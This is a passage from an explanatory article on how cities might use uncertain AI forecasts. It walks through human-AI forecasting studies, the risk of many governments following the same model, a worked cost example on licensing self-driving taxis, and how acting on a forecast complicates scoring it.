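An earlier trial, the 2024 study by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues that Metaculus cites, was more encouraging. A GPT-4 Turbo assistant made people's forecasts more accurate, even when the researchers had instructed it to be overconfident. Pérez-Ortiz notes that the assistant didn't make the forecasts more alike.

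AI systems have improved a great deal since then, and the best may now forecast better than most of the people they advise. In Csaszar and colleagues' Kickstarter tournament, human input did not improve the best model's forecasts.

People also have to know when to ignore a model. In a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved their work on tasks it was good at. On a problem chosen to be beyond its abilities, consultants who used it were less likely to find the right answer than those who didn't. A city official can't easily tell whether a third-order forecast is within a model's abilities.

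#### What if everyone gets the same advice?

Advisers who use the same model may also make the same mistakes, and the startup experiment does not rule this out. The lists from people with the chatbot were further from the average list, which the researchers interpreted as less agreement. But the average included all participants, most of whom had no chatbot, and longer lists also tended to be further from it. People with the chatbot could have written lists very similar to each other's that were still far from the average.

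In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically that when several firms adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can become worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any one firm's own judgement. There appears to be no comparable study of governments using language models. But if 40 cities consult the same model about self-driving taxis and it misses an effect, all 40 could be unprepared for it.

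### How a city could use an uncertain forecast

Suppose a city is deciding whether to license self-driving taxis. A model forecasts that the taxis could cause the bus network to collapse, which would cost the city $300 million (all numbers here are invented). It gives a 50% chance that taxi fares will halve, a 40% chance that a third of bus passengers will then leave, and a 50% chance that the network will then collapse. The probability of this third-order effect is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%, if we ignore other ways the network could collapse.

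The city has three options besides doing nothing:

- Issue two-year licences and require taxi firms to share trip data. This costs $2 million and halves the chance of a collapse, because the city can keep taxis off the main bus routes when it renews the licences.
- Subsidise the buses. This costs $40 million and prevents 90% of collapses.
- Ban the taxis. This prevents every collapse but gives up $120 million worth of cheaper and safer travel.

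Short licences prevent an average loss of 0.1 × 0.5 × $300 million, or $15 million, for a net gain of $13 million. A ban prevents an average loss of $30 million but costs $120 million, so the city would be $90 million worse off. The first row of this table shows these results, in millions of dollars compared with doing nothing. The other rows show what happens if the warning signs appear, assuming that the costs stay the same:

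| Chance of collapse if the city does nothing | Short licences | Bus subsidy | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (today) | +13 | −13 | −90 |
| 20% (fares have halved) | +28 | +14 | −60 |
| 50% (a third of passengers have also left) | +73 | +95 | +30 |

The forecast doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. Short licences are the best choice at any probability from about 1.3% to 32%, so the city should make the same decision whether the model's forecast is 3% or 30%. This partly answers Croy's objection to relying on reversibility, since a rough estimate of the probability is enough when the safeguard is cheap. The size of the harm also matters. At a probability of 10%, even a ban would be better than doing nothing if a collapse cost more than $1.2 billion.

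Fares and passenger numbers are early indicators that the city can check long before the network is in danger. If fares halve, the chance of collapse rises to 20% and short licences are still the best choice. If a third of passengers then leave, the chance rises to 50% and the subsidy becomes worthwhile. If fares haven't fallen after several years, the city can relax the licence rules at little cost. It should decide in advance which figures would trigger each change, because agreeing on them will be harder once taxi firms and bus drivers have something to lose.

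The costs of cheap safeguards can add up. Suppose the model warns of 60 separate risks like this one, and the city spends $2 million on each. If each risk has a 10% chance of happening, the money is well spent. If the chance is only 1%, each safeguard prevents an average loss of $1.5 million, and the city spends $30 million more than it saves. A city that acts on long lists of warnings therefore needs to know how well calibrated the model is, even if it doesn't need an accurate figure for any single risk.

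### When acting on a forecast changes the outcome

Suppose the forecast chance of the bus network collapsing reaches 50%, the city subsidises the buses, and the network survives. The 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). A 90% forecast would have scored 0.81, and a 10% forecast 0.01. The 10% forecast would have scored best, even though relying on it might have left the city without buses.

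A forecast can also help cause the outcome it predicts. Pérez-Ortiz warns that forecasts may do this by influencing decision-makers, markets or public opinion. If the city publishes the 50% figure, bus drivers may look for other jobs and passengers may buy cars. The network could then collapse partly because of the forecast, and a model that had exaggerated the danger would look accurate.

To avoid both problems, the city could ask the model before deciding to forecast the chance of collapse with a subsidy and the chance without one. It can later score the forecast for whichever option it chose. It can also score the model's forecasts of taxi fares and passenger numbers for the period before anyone acted on them.

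Scoring both conditional forecasts would take a randomized trial, like the one suggested for the nursery fine. For example, a national government that could afford to support only half of its struggling bus networks could choose which ones at random. Without such a trial, researchers would have to compare cities that made different choices, and they couldn't do that if every city followed the same model's advice.
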